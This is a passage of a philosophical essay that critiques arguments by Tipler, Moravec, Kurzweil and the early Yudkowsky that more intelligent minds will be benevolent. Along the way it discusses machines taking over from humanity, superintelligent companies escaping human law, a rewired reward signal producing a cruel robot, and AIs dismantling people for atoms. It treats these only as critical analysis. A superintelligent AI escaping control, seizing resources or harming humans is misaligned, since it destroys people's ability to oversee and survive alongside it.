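John Leslie, a philosopher who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in 1995, noticed that this motive keeps changing. Sometimes the engineers of the far future need detailed knowledge of the past to control a chaotic universe, sometimes they seem to want it for pleasure, and sometimes they want to compensate us for the miseries of our present lives. Leslie doubted the first motive, because he thought engineers who wanted to exploit chaos would do something like nudge large asteroids onto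 slightly different courses, not reconstruct what dead butterflies had done. This seems right, since you can balance a broom by knowing which way it is leaning now, without knowing its history.

Curiosity is also weak evidence of kindness. If emulated people are conscious, historians who emulated every possible past would inflict every torture those pasts contain. Tipler points out that an emulation need not repeat the past, because it could begin at the moment of death. But then the historians would learn much less about the past, and learning about it was their reason for resurrecting anyone.

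Oppy saw no reason why the owners of such computers would want to emulate people who had actually lived. He also saw no reason to expect cooperative exploration and colonisation in the future, since it had "hardly characterised our history". Tipler uses game theory to answer that objection.

### The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, a player always scores more by defecting: 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. But two players who both reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

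Now suppose that after every round there is a chance w that the same two players will meet again. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose work Tipler relies on, made famous a strategy called tit-for-tat. It cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the other player did last. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, so each can expect a total of

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

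A player who always defects against tit-for-tat gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). A subtler cheat defects and cooperates by turns. Tit-for-tat is always one step behind, so the cheat gets 5, then 0, then 5 again, and expects

5 + 5w² + 5w⁴ + … = 5/(1 − w²).

Tit-for-tat is stable if no other strategy does better against it, and Axelrod showed that we only need to check constant defection and alternation. Tit-for-tat does at least as well as constant defection when w ≥ 1/2. It does at least as well as alternation when 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5/(1 − w²), which simplifies to 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, or w ≥ 2/3.

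| Chance of another round | Tit-for-tat | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| 2/3 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| 9/10 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 26.3 |

Tipler thinks that w will be very close to 1 near the Omega Point. Once there are no horizons, any two minds can expect to deal with each other, at least indirectly, an infinite number of times. Each will therefore serve its own interests best by treating the others well until they give it a reason not to.

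The mathematics supports a weaker conclusion than this, because constant defection is also stable. In a population of defectors, a lone tit-for-tat player loses the first round to everyone it meets and never makes up the loss. But if w is 9/10, tit-for-tat players get 30 points from one another and 9 from a defector, while defectors get 10 from one another. A small group of tit-for-tat players therefore outscores the defectors even if only about 5 per cent of its members' dealings are with each other. This supports Tipler's argument, because it shows that cooperation can start in a small group and spread, although this cooperation protects only those who are playing the game.

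### The dead cannot retaliate

An emulated person cannot make a move in this game, so whoever runs the computer can defect in every round without retaliation. Defecting every time is worth 5/(1 − w), where w is the chance of another round, while cooperating is worth 3/(1 − w). The gain from exploiting the emulated person therefore grows as w rises. Tipler saw the problem and wrote that the resurrected dead could not "pay for or enforce" their immortality.

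Tipler tries to get around this problem with what he calls cheap altruism. A player who treats everyone well by default avoids having to work out who can retaliate, and Tipler thinks this is worth doing whenever kindness requires little enough sacrifice. People often behave like this. We are polite to strangers we will never see again, partly because it would be tiresome to calculate each time whether rudeness was safe. But a mind with unlimited computing power could identify the powerless as easily as it could be kind to them, so treating everyone well by default would save it no trouble.

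One could defend Tipler by arguing that the minds of the far future might expect to die and be resurrected themselves, and so would want a custom of looking after the dead. A generation that deleted its ancestors might set a bad example to its descendants. This defence has some force, and every generation would have a reason to keep the custom, because there would always be another generation before the end. But a generation could look after its own recent dead without extending the custom to creatures who lived trillions of years earlier and never contributed to it.

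Tipler claims that the final minds will behave well and will also be loving. He uses the economist Gary Becker's definition, under which one person loves another if the other's welfare, as the other measures it, is among his ultimate aims, and if he is happier because the other is happier. A tit-for-tat player satisfies neither condition, since she cooperates for the sake of her own score and would stop if cooperating no longer raised it. Tipler admits that his argument is "nonrigorous", but he says that the converse is completely rigorous: if the final minds do grant us immortality, they will have done it out of love. This is also false, since they might keep us as a historical archive, as something like pets, or because deleting us would take too much effort.

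Tipler also uses Becker's Rotten Kid Theorem. Suppose a father divides the family's income equally between his son and his daughter. The son dislikes his sister and could get $10 for himself by a trick that would cost her $30. The family would then have $20 less, and after the father divided what was left, each child would be $10 worse off, so the son doesn't do it. Tipler thinks similar reasoning could help the Omega Point turn even Hitler's hatred into love. But the theorem assumes a loving father who controls the money, so although it may explain how a benevolent God would keep order in heaven, it doesn't show that God would be benevolent.

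Tipler does much the same when he observes that doing good would require hardly more of the Omega Point than doing evil, and infers that we can count on the good, "especially if the Person making the choice is basically good". If both require about as much, that gives no reason to choose either, so the argument depends entirely on the assumption that the Person is basically good.

It is also unclear who the players would be. On Leslie's reading, the final minds are eager to fuse into a single person. That person would have no equals to trade favours with, so Axelrod's results would not apply to it. If the minds stay separate, the game theory applies, but there is no single mind whose character we could rely on.

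### Sandberg's replies

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish transhumanist, took Tipler more seriously than most scientists did. In *Re: The Physics of Immortality* (1998), a summary of the theory for the Extropians' mailing list, he described the physics as largely engineering problems, but called the final mind's niceness and its resurrection of the dead "the weak part". He thought the argument for them was not that bad, but that it made the whole theory look silly.

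One of his objections was that some simulations of the Prisoner's Dilemma never settle down. When everyone plays tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates does just as well, because nobody defects. Players who always cooperate can then multiply by chance until a defector appears and exploits them. Defection spreads, small groups of tit-for-tat players start to do better than the defectors around them, and the cycle begins again. The mathematicians Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, whom Tipler cites in support, had described such oscillations in 1989. An infinite future could contain infinitely many of these cycles, and so infinitely many wars.

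Sandberg could also imagine many kinds of final mind. There might be one benevolent being, as Tipler hoped, or a complicated program with no purpose except to survive, or a crowd of rivals that kept competing and changing without ever reaching a stable state. Any of these could process infinite information, which is all that Tipler's physics requires of life.

Sandberg conceded that if resurrection took few enough resources, some altruist among many beings with different aims might well do it. His best objection is that a sadist could then do it too, and could raise us all into an eternal hell. Both might happen to the same person, since an emulation is easy to copy. Tipler needs a reason to think that the kind minds could stop the cruel ones, and stopping them is harder if resurrection takes so few resources that anybody can do it.

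### Who would be raised

Tipler expects our share of the universe's wealth to keep shrinking while the amount we receive grows without limit. This is possible. If total wealth quadruples each period while our share of it halves, we have twice as much each time. But this shows only that the final minds could be generous to us at little expense to themselves, not that they would be. Few millionaires feed every pigeon in their city, though it would take a negligible part of their fortune.

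Tipler thinks the computers of the far future could resurrect every cockroach and fly that ever lived, and may do so in the course of their research, but will have no motive to keep them alive. In his view, people deserve eternal life because, with enough memory, they could program themselves to solve any problem that can be solved. Most animals cannot, though he thinks pets will survive because their owners will want them. If superior minds may discard those below some threshold, which minds survive depends on where they set it. Tipler can answer that his threshold marks a real difference, since no computer can solve problems that a universal computer with enough memory cannot. But it is hard to see why that should decide who goes on living, when a dog that will never program itself can still enjoy its life.

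Tipler does not quite promise heaven to every human being. The Omega Point might decline to raise someone it considered irretrievably evil, or might try to reform him. Tipler treats reform as a game, like chess, between the Omega Point and the sinner. A human brain can store about 10^15 bits, or roughly a thousand years of experience, so the game must end. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that perfect play in any finite game of this type always leads to the same result, but not that the result favours God. If the Omega Point gave the sinner more memory so that the game could continue, he might hold out for ever, and Tipler says that this would be hell. He takes the Omega Point's unwillingness to ever give up on anyone as proof of its infinite love. Teilhard also allowed for people who refuse to the end, but in his account they break away.

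### Theologians and a physicist

*Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, held a symposium on the book in 1995. The German theologian Wolfhart Pannenberg, whose work had influenced Tipler, was the most sympathetic contributor. In *Breaking a Taboo*, Pannenberg (1995) said that theologians should be ashamed if an atheist physicist could take the resurrection of the dead more seriously than they did. He added that theology has its own reasons to believe that God will hold on to his creatures, whatever physicists conclude. Pannenberg starts from God's love, so he does not need to derive it from self-interest.

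Frank Birtel, a mathematician at Tipler's university, defended the project in *Contributions of Tipler's Omega Point Theory* (1995) and called it the best attempt yet to integrate science and religion. He also remarked that the book mostly neglects ethics and rests on a trust in reality as "one, true, and good." The neglect of ethics is odd in a book that promises a loving God, and on Birtel's account the book takes on trust much of what Tipler was supposed to prove. The astronomer Donald York had great fun with the book, but complained in *Something to Offend Everyone* (1995) that Tipler uses the word "proof" freely and then makes clear in the final chapters that he has yet to prove the basic theory.

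In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), Deutsch proposed that it must be possible to build a machine that can simulate any physically possible environment. Such a machine needs unlimited memory and unlimited computational steps, and Deutsch took up Tipler's physics because it allows both. But he objected to Tipler's theology, arguing that the Omega Point is a limit that life approaches, not a being that exists at some moment. At any time before the end, even the most advanced minds know only a finite amount, so they can still be mistaken about morals as well as physics.

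In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch hoped that knowledge could grow for ever even without Tipler's collapse, perhaps powered by dark energy. He also argued that all evils come from a lack of knowledge. This is close to the claim that more mind brings more goodness, and is probably its most attractive version. But Deutsch did not think progress was guaranteed, since people can always fail to look for the knowledge they lack.

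### What Tipler wrote in 2007

In 1994 Tipler dismissed fears of intelligent machines. He said that they would become cleverer than us and dominate civilisation, and asked, "So what?" He compared restricting them to racism and warned that it would be suicidal, because only machines can survive near the end of time and only they can bring us back. His advice is good only if the machines will want to resurrect us.

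In his 2007 paper on intelligent life, Tipler considers the fear that self-copying space probes might escape the control of the species that built them. He replies that the same fear applies to our biological descendants, and that we do not know whether our successors will be "good or bad by our standards". This is quite an effective reply to someone who trusts our descendants but not our machines, but it is surprising given Tipler's earlier book.

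The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, because in 1994 Tipler said only that altruism would probably prevail, and one can think something probable without knowing it. He might also have meant that our successors will be good by some better standard than ours. But he had defined love as caring about another person's welfare as that person measures it, so minds that loved us in his sense could hardly be bad by our standards.

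A more promising answer is that he was writing about different beings. The probes would spread through the galaxy fairly soon, whereas the loving minds would appear near the end, when the horizons have gone and everyone must deal with everyone else forever. Life might then be ruthless for trillions of years before it became kind. But Tipler's argument requires kindness earlier. The horizons disappear only if life steers the collapse, which it can do only if it already cooperates across the universe. Yet the endless dealings that are supposed to make cooperation worthwhile become possible only once the horizons are disappearing. In the same paper, he says that the speed of light would prevent anyone from governing even a single galaxy. And even if kindness did arrive at the end, the people to whom Tipler had said "So what?", those alive when the machines took over, could not rely on it.

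## Moravec and Kurzweil on intelligence filling the universe

Tipler offered little to the people who will be alive when machines take over. Moravec, who built robots at Carnegie Mellon University, gave them more thought. He expected machines to replace them, and he welcomed this. In a passage of *Mind Children* (1988) reproduced in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*, he foresees a world in which a "tide of cultural change" has swept humanity away and its "own artificial progeny" have taken over.

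Moravec argues that for most of the history of life, genes carried nearly all information. Brains, speech, books and computers now carry a growing share. Culture changes far faster than genes do, but it still depends on human bodies. Once machines can repair, copy and improve themselves, he predicts, culture will no longer depend on us, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He does not think anything was aiming at this outcome. He calls evolution "blind to the future" and thinks it gave us a little foresight, perhaps by accident. He therefore accepts the first premise as a description of the past and bases the second on engineering.

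In *After Life*, Moravec (1989) estimated how much computing a human mind requires. The retina sends the brain about a million signals, ten times a second, and a computer needs at least 100 instructions to work out each one, or a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by a compromise figure of 10,000 and got ten trillion instructions per second. That was 10,000 times the power of the fastest supercomputer on sale. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, so he expected a supercomputer to reach that level in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty. The estimate is crude, but at that pace a tenfold error would move the date by less than seven years.

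Moravec wanted people to be able to join the machines. He imagined a robot surgeon who simulates a patient's brain one thin layer at a time, lets her press a button to check that she feels no difference, and then removes the original layer. When her skull is empty, she wakes in a new body. She can now think a thousand times faster, make copies of herself and swap memories with others, until most of her memories are someone else's. The story ends with a "supercivilization" that spreads outward from the Sun and turns lifeless matter into mind, perhaps eventually throughout the universe.

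*Mind Children* also describes descendants who reconstruct the Earth's past inhabitants in simulation, so the dead might take part in this future too. Steinhart connects this idea with Barrow and Tipler. In a 1992 essay, *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec wrote about future minds replaying human history, though he did not suggest that they would do this for our sake. He argued that if they spent even a tiny part of their power on it, they would replay it so many times that we are almost certainly living in a replay now.

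### A long retirement

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) described the future of everyone who stayed human. Robots would do all the work, governments would tax the companies that ran them, and people would draw a pension from birth. He called this "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race". To protect it, people would keep the vote for themselves and write the law, including human rights, into the motives of the machines that managed the companies, so that a company would have "no desire to cheat".

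In this arrangement, people install the machines' good behaviour. For example, Moravec's earlier article describes a robot that learns from internal signals of success and trouble. If the robot can model other minds, and a module sends a trouble signal whenever it detects distress in one of them, the robot will learn to be kind. But if someone rewired the module to send a success signal instead, the same robot would learn to cause distress, and it would be no less intelligent.

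Moravec did not expect the arrangement to last. He thought companies would move their research into space, where land is free and nobody collects taxes. If the parent company went bankrupt, its machines would carry on as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife", rewriting their own programs while the old laws faded. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for Wired, Platt objected that Moravec was adding a second set of rules to deal with machines that broke the first, and that the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said that designing these machines and their laws would be the most important thing humanity ever did, which few people were saying in 1995.

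Moravec called the beings in space "Exes", because they would be ex-companies and ex-humans. An Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably "be eaten", and he thought this might be the usual fate of people who stayed too long on Earth. In an interview excerpt in Elon University's collection of predictions, he described the machines' territory expanding toward the Earth and said, "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions."

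Moravec did argue that the Exes would be decent to one another. They would live for a very long time and remember billions of acquaintances, so cheats would soon run out of partners. Tipler made much the same argument about the minds at the end of time. Neither argument protects those with nothing to offer a partner, such as a pensioner on Earth. Moravec also asked why any ex-human would "choose to become a psychopath". Presumably a decent person would not, but that doesn't tell us how the ex-companies would behave, since they were never people.

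His remaining argument was that the machines are our children. In *Robot*, Moravec (1998) wrote that they will "share our goals and values" and that we can think of them as "children of our minds". In another excerpt from the interview, in Elon University's *Superhumanism*, he says that they will no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. But parents die of old age, not because their children take their carbon for other uses. Moravec's future may be good for us if "us" includes the machines, but he promised people who want to remain human a few pleasant generations at most.

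### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil is far more reassuring. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) proposes a law that evolution, including the evolution of technology, speeds up because each stage produces the tools for the next. His contribution to Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004) gives an example: engineers designed the first computers on paper, but computers now work out many of the details of their successors. He also describes a second feedback, in which a technology attracts more money as it becomes more useful for its price, so its rate of growth increases.

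Kurzweil thinks that the rate of technical progress doubles every decade, and concludes that the twenty-first century will bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He seems to have counted each decade at the rate it ends with, which gives

10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years.

Counting continuously lowers the estimate to about 15,000 years of progress, which is still a lot. The bigger problem is that nobody has a unit for measuring progress. Kurzweil does have good data on something narrower, the amount of computation a dollar buys.

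In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil tracks how much computation a dollar buys from 1939 to 2023, through several changes of technology. He reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much in 2023 as in 2005, which means the amount doubled about every sixteen months. In 2005 he had said that the power of information technology was doubling about every year, which would have produced a gain of more than 200,000 times. Growth was still remarkably fast, but it was slower than he had said, and these figures show little sign that the growth rate itself was increasing.

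Bess, in *Appendix L*, objects that every real exponential trend eventually exhausts or disrupts itself. Kurzweil answers that individual technologies do reach their limits, but others replace them, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He has been right about this for longer than most of his critics expected. Since 1999 he has also stuck to his prediction that a machine would converse as well as a person by 2029. AI experts surveyed in 2018 estimated that human-level machines would arrive around 2060, but forecasters have since moved their estimates to his date or earlier. This record gives some support to the second premise, that superintelligence will arrive.

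His evidence for a law covering all of evolution is much weaker. He plots the milestones of life and technology by how long ago each occurred and how long the next one took to follow. When both scales are logarithmic, the points fall roughly on a straight line. He gets a similar line by combining fifteen lists of milestones from different authors, and takes this as proof that the pattern doesn't come from his own choice of events.

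But all fifteen authors were looking back from about the same moment. In Kurzweil's chart, the next milestone after the origin of life, nearly four billion years ago, comes two billion years later. The next one after the personal computer, some thirty years before his book, comes fourteen years later. Each gap is about half the time that remained until the present. Someone who lists one event from ten thousand years ago, one from a thousand, one from a hundred and one from ten will get the same kind of line. People do make lists this way, because they know and care more about the recent past. The writer Kevin Kelly pointed out in 2006 that whenever someone draws such a curve, it seems to be reaching its climax at that moment.

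### Six epochs

Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs according to where information is held. Steinhart matches Teilhard's stages to these epochs roughly as follows.

| Kurzweil's epoch | Where the information is | Teilhard's nearest stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms | Atoms |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Living cells |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of nerve cells | Animals, then human reflection |
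| 4. Technology | Hardware and software | Machines in the noosphere |
| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Human minds joined to machines | The super-Brain |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere | Omega |

In 2024, Kurzweil placed us in the fourth epoch, and he expects the fifth to begin around 2029. In the sixth, intelligence spreads from the Earth and reorganises matter until it computes as efficiently as physics allows. How long this takes depends on whether anything can travel faster than light. Kurzweil admits this is highly speculative, but says if there is a way round the speed of light, our descendants will find it.

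Kurzweil's scheme most resembles Teilhard's in the first four rows, but any history of the universe from atoms to computers would look much the same there. They differ in the sixth, because Teilhard's Omega already exists and draws people toward it, while Kurzweil says that the universe is "not conscious – yet" and leaves it to us to make it so. Bess compares this to an acorn growing into an oak, and places Kurzweil with Hegel and Teilhard among those who think that the cosmos is heading for a set end. The comparison fits the sixth epoch, which Kurzweil calls "the ultimate destiny of the Singularity and of the universe". But it has the same weakness as Wright's comparison of the biosphere to a plant, since neither the universe nor the biosphere has known ancestors.

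The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Omega Point* says that secular versions of Teilhard's concepts are central to Kurzweil's transhumanism. They may be, but the similarity doesn't show that Kurzweil got his ideas from Teilhard. When Kurzweil gives his own history of the Singularity in the opening chapter of the 2005 book, he names the mathematician John von Neumann, Good, Vinge, Moravec and a few others, but not Teilhard or Tipler. Teilhard's influence could have reached him indirectly through Moravec, who was one of the book's expert readers. Kurzweil's religious language also has a simpler source in his upbringing. His parents, who had fled the Holocaust, sent him to a Unitarian church that spent six months on each of the world's religions, and he describes his family's faith as a veneration of human creativity.

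### Love and the charts

Kurzweil makes his largest claim about goodness when he writes about God. In a passage of the 2005 book quoted in *ray kurzweil is evidence for* (2014), he says that complexity, elegance, knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love all increase as evolution proceeds. Religions ascribe the same qualities to God without limit, so he concludes, in a line Steinhart quotes, that evolution "moves inexorably toward our conception of God", though it never reaches it.

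Kurzweil's charts plot the price of computation and the dates of milestones. These have at least some connection with complexity, knowledge and intelligence, but none with love, which he puts at the end of his list after spending hundreds of pages on the other items. Mammals do nurse and defend their young, which most fish do not, but Kurzweil faces the same difficulty as Teilhard, since chimpanzees are devoted mothers and also go on raids to kill their neighbours.

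Kurzweil may mean less by "love" than the word suggests. In a quotation collected in *Ray Kurzweil on Accelerating Change*, he says that our civilisation will fill nearby matter with "emotional intelligence (the ability to love, for example)". Elsewhere he observes that machines will be able to join into one and separate again, and that "humans call this falling in love". If love is an ability to understand feelings or to share data, it probably will grow along with intelligence, but neither ability requires goodwill. A swindler needs a good deal of emotional intelligence to prey on lonely widows, and two computers can share all their data without any concern for anyone's welfare.

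Kurzweil does not always include love when he describes the purpose of the universe. The New York Review of Books quotes him as saying that this purpose, like that of our lives, is "to move toward greater intelligence and knowledge". In describing the fifth epoch, he warns that the Singularity will also make us better at acting on our destructive inclinations, "so its full story has not yet been written". The warning is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with an inexorable movement toward God. In 2024 he added evidence that many measures of human well-being have improved with technology. This evidence comes closer to supporting his view, but it concerns how well people live rather than how well they treat those in their power.

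### Danger and merger

Kurzweil acknowledges that the technology is dangerous. His 2005 book has a long chapter on the perils of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (which includes AI). He concedes there that nothing can give absolute protection against an unfriendly strong AI. He recommends an open market, in which each small advance has to win acceptance, as the best way to get human values into the machines. He is confident mainly because he expects AI to be inside our bodies and brains, so it "will reflect our values because it will be us".

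By 2024 Kurzweil described the stakes more starkly. If we meet the challenges, he writes, we will transform life for the better by 2045, "yet if we fail, our very survival is in question". He names engineered pandemics and self-replicating machines among the possible catastrophes. He also discusses AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, and finds several lines of safety research promising. He is advising people who could still fail, and they would not need the advice if evolution guaranteed the result.

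The cosmic story therefore does little to support Kurzweil's optimism about humans. If the universe never wakes up, because the speed of light is a firm limit and the galaxies are too far apart, people who had merged with their machines would be no worse off. The universe could also wake up after the merger had failed, with the new minds separate from ours. Kurzweil considers this case only for people who refuse enhancement. He expects superhuman minds to seem to them like "devoted servants" who will satisfy their wishes with a trivial part of their own power.

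Kurzweil tests this in an imaginary conversation between himself, a woman called Molly from 2004, a machine called George from 2048 and a few historical guests. George says that his kind feel reverence for their biological heritage. Kurzweil adds that all life on Earth makes up less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so it will be well worth keeping, as we try to preserve the rain forest. "That's just what I was afraid of," says Molly. She has the stronger position, because Kurzweil, like Tipler, shows that keeping us would take few resources but relies on George's good nature to explain why machines would choose to do it.

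The merger is a better argument because the higher mind would consist of people, as in Teilhard's super-Brain. But Kurzweil also says the biological part of our intelligence has a fixed capacity, while the machine part will at least double every year. If the two start equal, the biological part will be about a thousandth of the machine part after ten years and a millionth after twenty. Whether the whole still has your values will then depend almost entirely on the machine part's values. Kurzweil can reply that most of what is in a grown woman's mind arrived after her childhood, and she is still herself. That reply is reasonable if the machine part grows out of her own experience, but less so if she buys it ready-made.

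The timing is a more serious problem. Kurzweil expects machines to match people by 2029 and surpass them soon afterwards, and brains to be connected to the cloud during the 2030s. He says we will engineer those connections "aided by superhuman AI". On his schedule, people will have to rely on a superhuman machine to help design what goes into their heads before that machine is part of anybody.

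## What early singularitarians took from these cosmologies

Moravec and Kurzweil expected competition and cheaper computers to produce superintelligence, whether or not anyone tried to hurry it. In 1996 Yudkowsky, a seventeen-year-old on the Extropians' mailing list, set out to bring it about sooner. That November, in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he announced an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*, which gave the "Interim Meaning Of Life" as "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He called the minds that would follow Powers, after the godlike beings in one of Vinge's novels. Three days later, in an exchange he copied to the list as *Interim purpose* (Yudkowsky, 1996), he wrote that the Powers would be ethical, and that he was more certain of this than of the sun rising tomorrow.

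In his early writing, Yudkowsky made the case for trusting a superintelligence more openly than almost anyone else has, and his case owes surprisingly little to Teilhard or Tipler. He later changed his mind completely. The LessWrong post *what does eliezer yudkowsky think of the meaning of life now* quotes a remark dismissing whatever he wrote before about 2003 as the work of a kid.

### How a Power would learn what matters

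In December 1996 Yudkowsky explained why he was sure that a superintelligence would be good. Most of our goals serve other goals. A woman crosses the room to get a tissue, wants the tissue to blow her nose, and wants to blow her nose because it itches. The chain ends at a dislike of itching, which evolution gave her without any justification. Yudkowsky thought that a mind which questioned all its goals would notice this and look for a goal that justified itself. He called such a goal the Meaning of Life, and argued that it should be the same for every observer, just as a correct explanation of consciousness would have to apply to every mind. He expected a superintelligence that had not yet found this goal to make finding it an interim goal, and to do what was good once it knew what that was.

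The tissue example shows the error in this reasoning. If the woman finds a tissue in her pocket, she stops crossing the room, because she was crossing it only to get one. Her dislike of itching doesn't serve any further goal, so learning that it has no justification gives her no reason to drop it, unless she also wants her goals to be justified. A Power might not want that, though Yudkowsky did. In January 1999 he asked for "a chain of logic leading right back to a blank slate".

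Yudkowsky made a better argument in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), a long reply to the other commentators in the debate around *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998). He reasoned that a mind which keeps rewriting itself has many chances to lose its arbitrary goals, and nothing will bring them back once they are gone, but it can work out again any goal that follows from the truth. He put the chance at 85 per cent that, beyond some level of intelligence, these rational goals are certain to win out over arbitrary ones.

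This is a reasonable point about goals that a mind loses by accident, but it is much weaker if the mind is protecting its goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, another of the thirteen, thought that a superintelligence would keep its most fundamental values, and that it was a mistake to expect a sufficiently clever being to rebel in favour of something worthier. He thought the only implausible thing about a superintelligence that turned the universe into as many park benches as possible was that someone would build it on purpose. Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that there is a rational goal for the mind to work out, and he admitted that there might not be one.

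### A bet that could not lose

He had an answer to that too. "If our lives have any objective meaning, the Powers will know that," he wrote in 1996. If they have none, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground us up for spare atoms. By 1999 he said he did not necessarily believe in objective morality, only that his best course was to act as if it existed. He did not know whether blowing up a K-Mart was wrong or just a matter of taste. But if everything was a matter of taste, he thought, no choice could be a mistake, so he might as well plan for the possibility that morality was objective.

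| | Build a superintelligence | Do not build one |
|---|---|---|
| **Some things have objective value** | It finds out what they are and brings them about | They may never come about |
| **Nothing has value** | Nothing is lost | Nothing is lost |

Suppose that p is the chance that some things have objective value, and G is how much better the world would then be with a superintelligence than without one. The expected advantage of building it is

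p × G + (1 − p) × 0 = pG.

This is positive for any nonzero p, however small. A person can therefore doubt that anything matters and still know what to do. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky gave a "moderate" probability to life being meaningless, but did not worry about it because that possibility "cancels out" when deciding where to put effort.

The top left-hand corner of the table assumes both that a superintelligence can discover what is valuable and that it will then care about it. Neither assumption implies that humans are among the valuable things. In 1996 Yudkowsky believed that they were, so he expected to survive and become a Power himself. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but no longer sure "that this precludes taking us apart for spare atoms", since simple efficiency might require it.

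*Singularity Analysis* reduces our fate to three questions: whether the new minds need atoms for anything, whether they consider humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade us by force. If they need the atoms and don't value humans, "we're dead". Yudkowsky said that he saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, and that they changed from month to month. So he still believed that more mind brings more goodness, but no longer assumed that this goodness would extend to us. He also continued to recommend building superintelligence, which is rare even among the few people who have separated these two beliefs so clearly.

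### Whose value?

In December 1996 Damien Sullivan, who posted as Twirlip of Greymist, asked Yudkowsky who was supposed to do the valuing. He saw no reason for a life's meaning to be the same for everybody. "My meaning of a chicken's life is to feed me," he wrote, and the chicken presumably sees it differently.

Dan Fabulich (1999), in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)*, turned this into an objection to the bet. Yudkowsky had assumed that either some goals have value for everyone or no goals have any. Fabulich pointed out that a goal might have value only to the agent who holds it. If an AI takes him apart for spare parts, the AI may consider this good and Fabulich may consider it bad, and if value is relative in this way, both are right. He should then not help build such an AI, even though its better reasoning means that it will win.

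In the table below, r is the chance that value is relative to an agent. L is the loss people should expect in that case, by their own standards, if somebody builds a superintelligence that disagrees with them.

| | Chance | Advantage to us of building | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Some things have objective value** | p | +G | 30% × 100 = +30 |
| **Nothing has value** | 1 − p − r | 0 | 30% × 0 = 0 |
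| **Value is real but relative to an agent** | r | −L | 40% × −100 = −40 |
| **Total** | | pG − rL | −10 |

The possibility that nothing matters still doesn't affect the decision, but the possibility that value is relative does. Whether to build now depends on how likely each view is and how much is at stake, and the original bet was supposed to make those estimates unnecessary. With other numbers the total would be positive, but Yudkowsky could no longer say that the numbers were irrelevant.

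Fabulich treats "relative to an agent" as another way of saying "subjective", which makes his objection seem weaker than it is. If two mothers are in the water with their sons and there is only one lifejacket, each may be right to want it for her own boy, and it may be objectively true that a mother has a special reason to save her own child. A moral realist can therefore agree that a superintelligence might know every moral truth, act on the ones that apply to it, and still be something people have good reason not to build.

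Yudkowsky replied within hours that the passage Fabulich had in mind was out of date. He said his design no longer relied on objective morality, because the AI would only assume that one of its options was "most correct", and Fabulich could add "to the AI" if he wished. This explains how a machine that starts without goals could begin to act, but it doesn't address the case Fabulich had just described, in which the most correct thing to the AI was to use him for parts.

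Yudkowsky had already noticed the gap the year before, and his comment on Vinge gives a more serious reply. He wrote that morality might depend on the observer and come from evolution, in which case he "could be suicidally wrong", but he gave rational goals, even hypothetical ones, precedence over arbitrary ones. That rule does rescue the bet, since it lets even a tiny chance of objective value outweigh everything that people merely happen to want. He still needed a reason to accept the rule, and the one he offered in 1999 was that "subjective" just means "evolution is pulling my strings". Evolution also produced the reasoning he trusted, though, and a woman's love for her son doesn't become worthless because it evolved. If Fabulich's possibility is true, her love is as good an example as we have of something that matters.

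### The race against nanotechnology

Even if the bet were sound, it would be a reason to build a superintelligence, not a reason to rush. Tim Freeman, who wrote to Yudkowsky in November 1996 after reading his web pages, also wanted the Singularity but objected to the hurry. He thought the aim should be to maximize the probability of reaching it. He said nobody had a clue how to build a stable transhuman society, or even one stable transhuman, and that it would be prudent to live long enough to wait. Yudkowsky answered that the fastest path was also the most likely to succeed, because if the Singularity had not happened by 2035, it never would.

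In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) feared that wars fought with nanotechnology, proposed machines that build things molecule by molecule, could sterilise the Earth. His remedy was a "seed AI", a program that begins less capable than a person but can repeatedly redesign itself, using the intelligence it gains each time. He aimed to complete the project by 2010, and preferably by 2005. By the end of 2010, no one had built the kind of seed AI he had planned, and no nanotechnological war had occurred.

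The argument for haste is reasonable in form. Suppose the world has a 3 per cent chance of destroying itself every year. If we wait ten years to build the machine, there is a 26 per cent chance that the world destroys itself first. If a machine built today has a 50 per cent chance of turning out good, waiting is worthwhile only if ten years' work would raise that chance to more than 68 per cent, which it might well do. But if a sufficiently intelligent machine is certain to be good, no amount of work can improve the odds, and waiting only adds risk. The belief that smart minds find moral truth therefore mattered a great deal to the case for haste.

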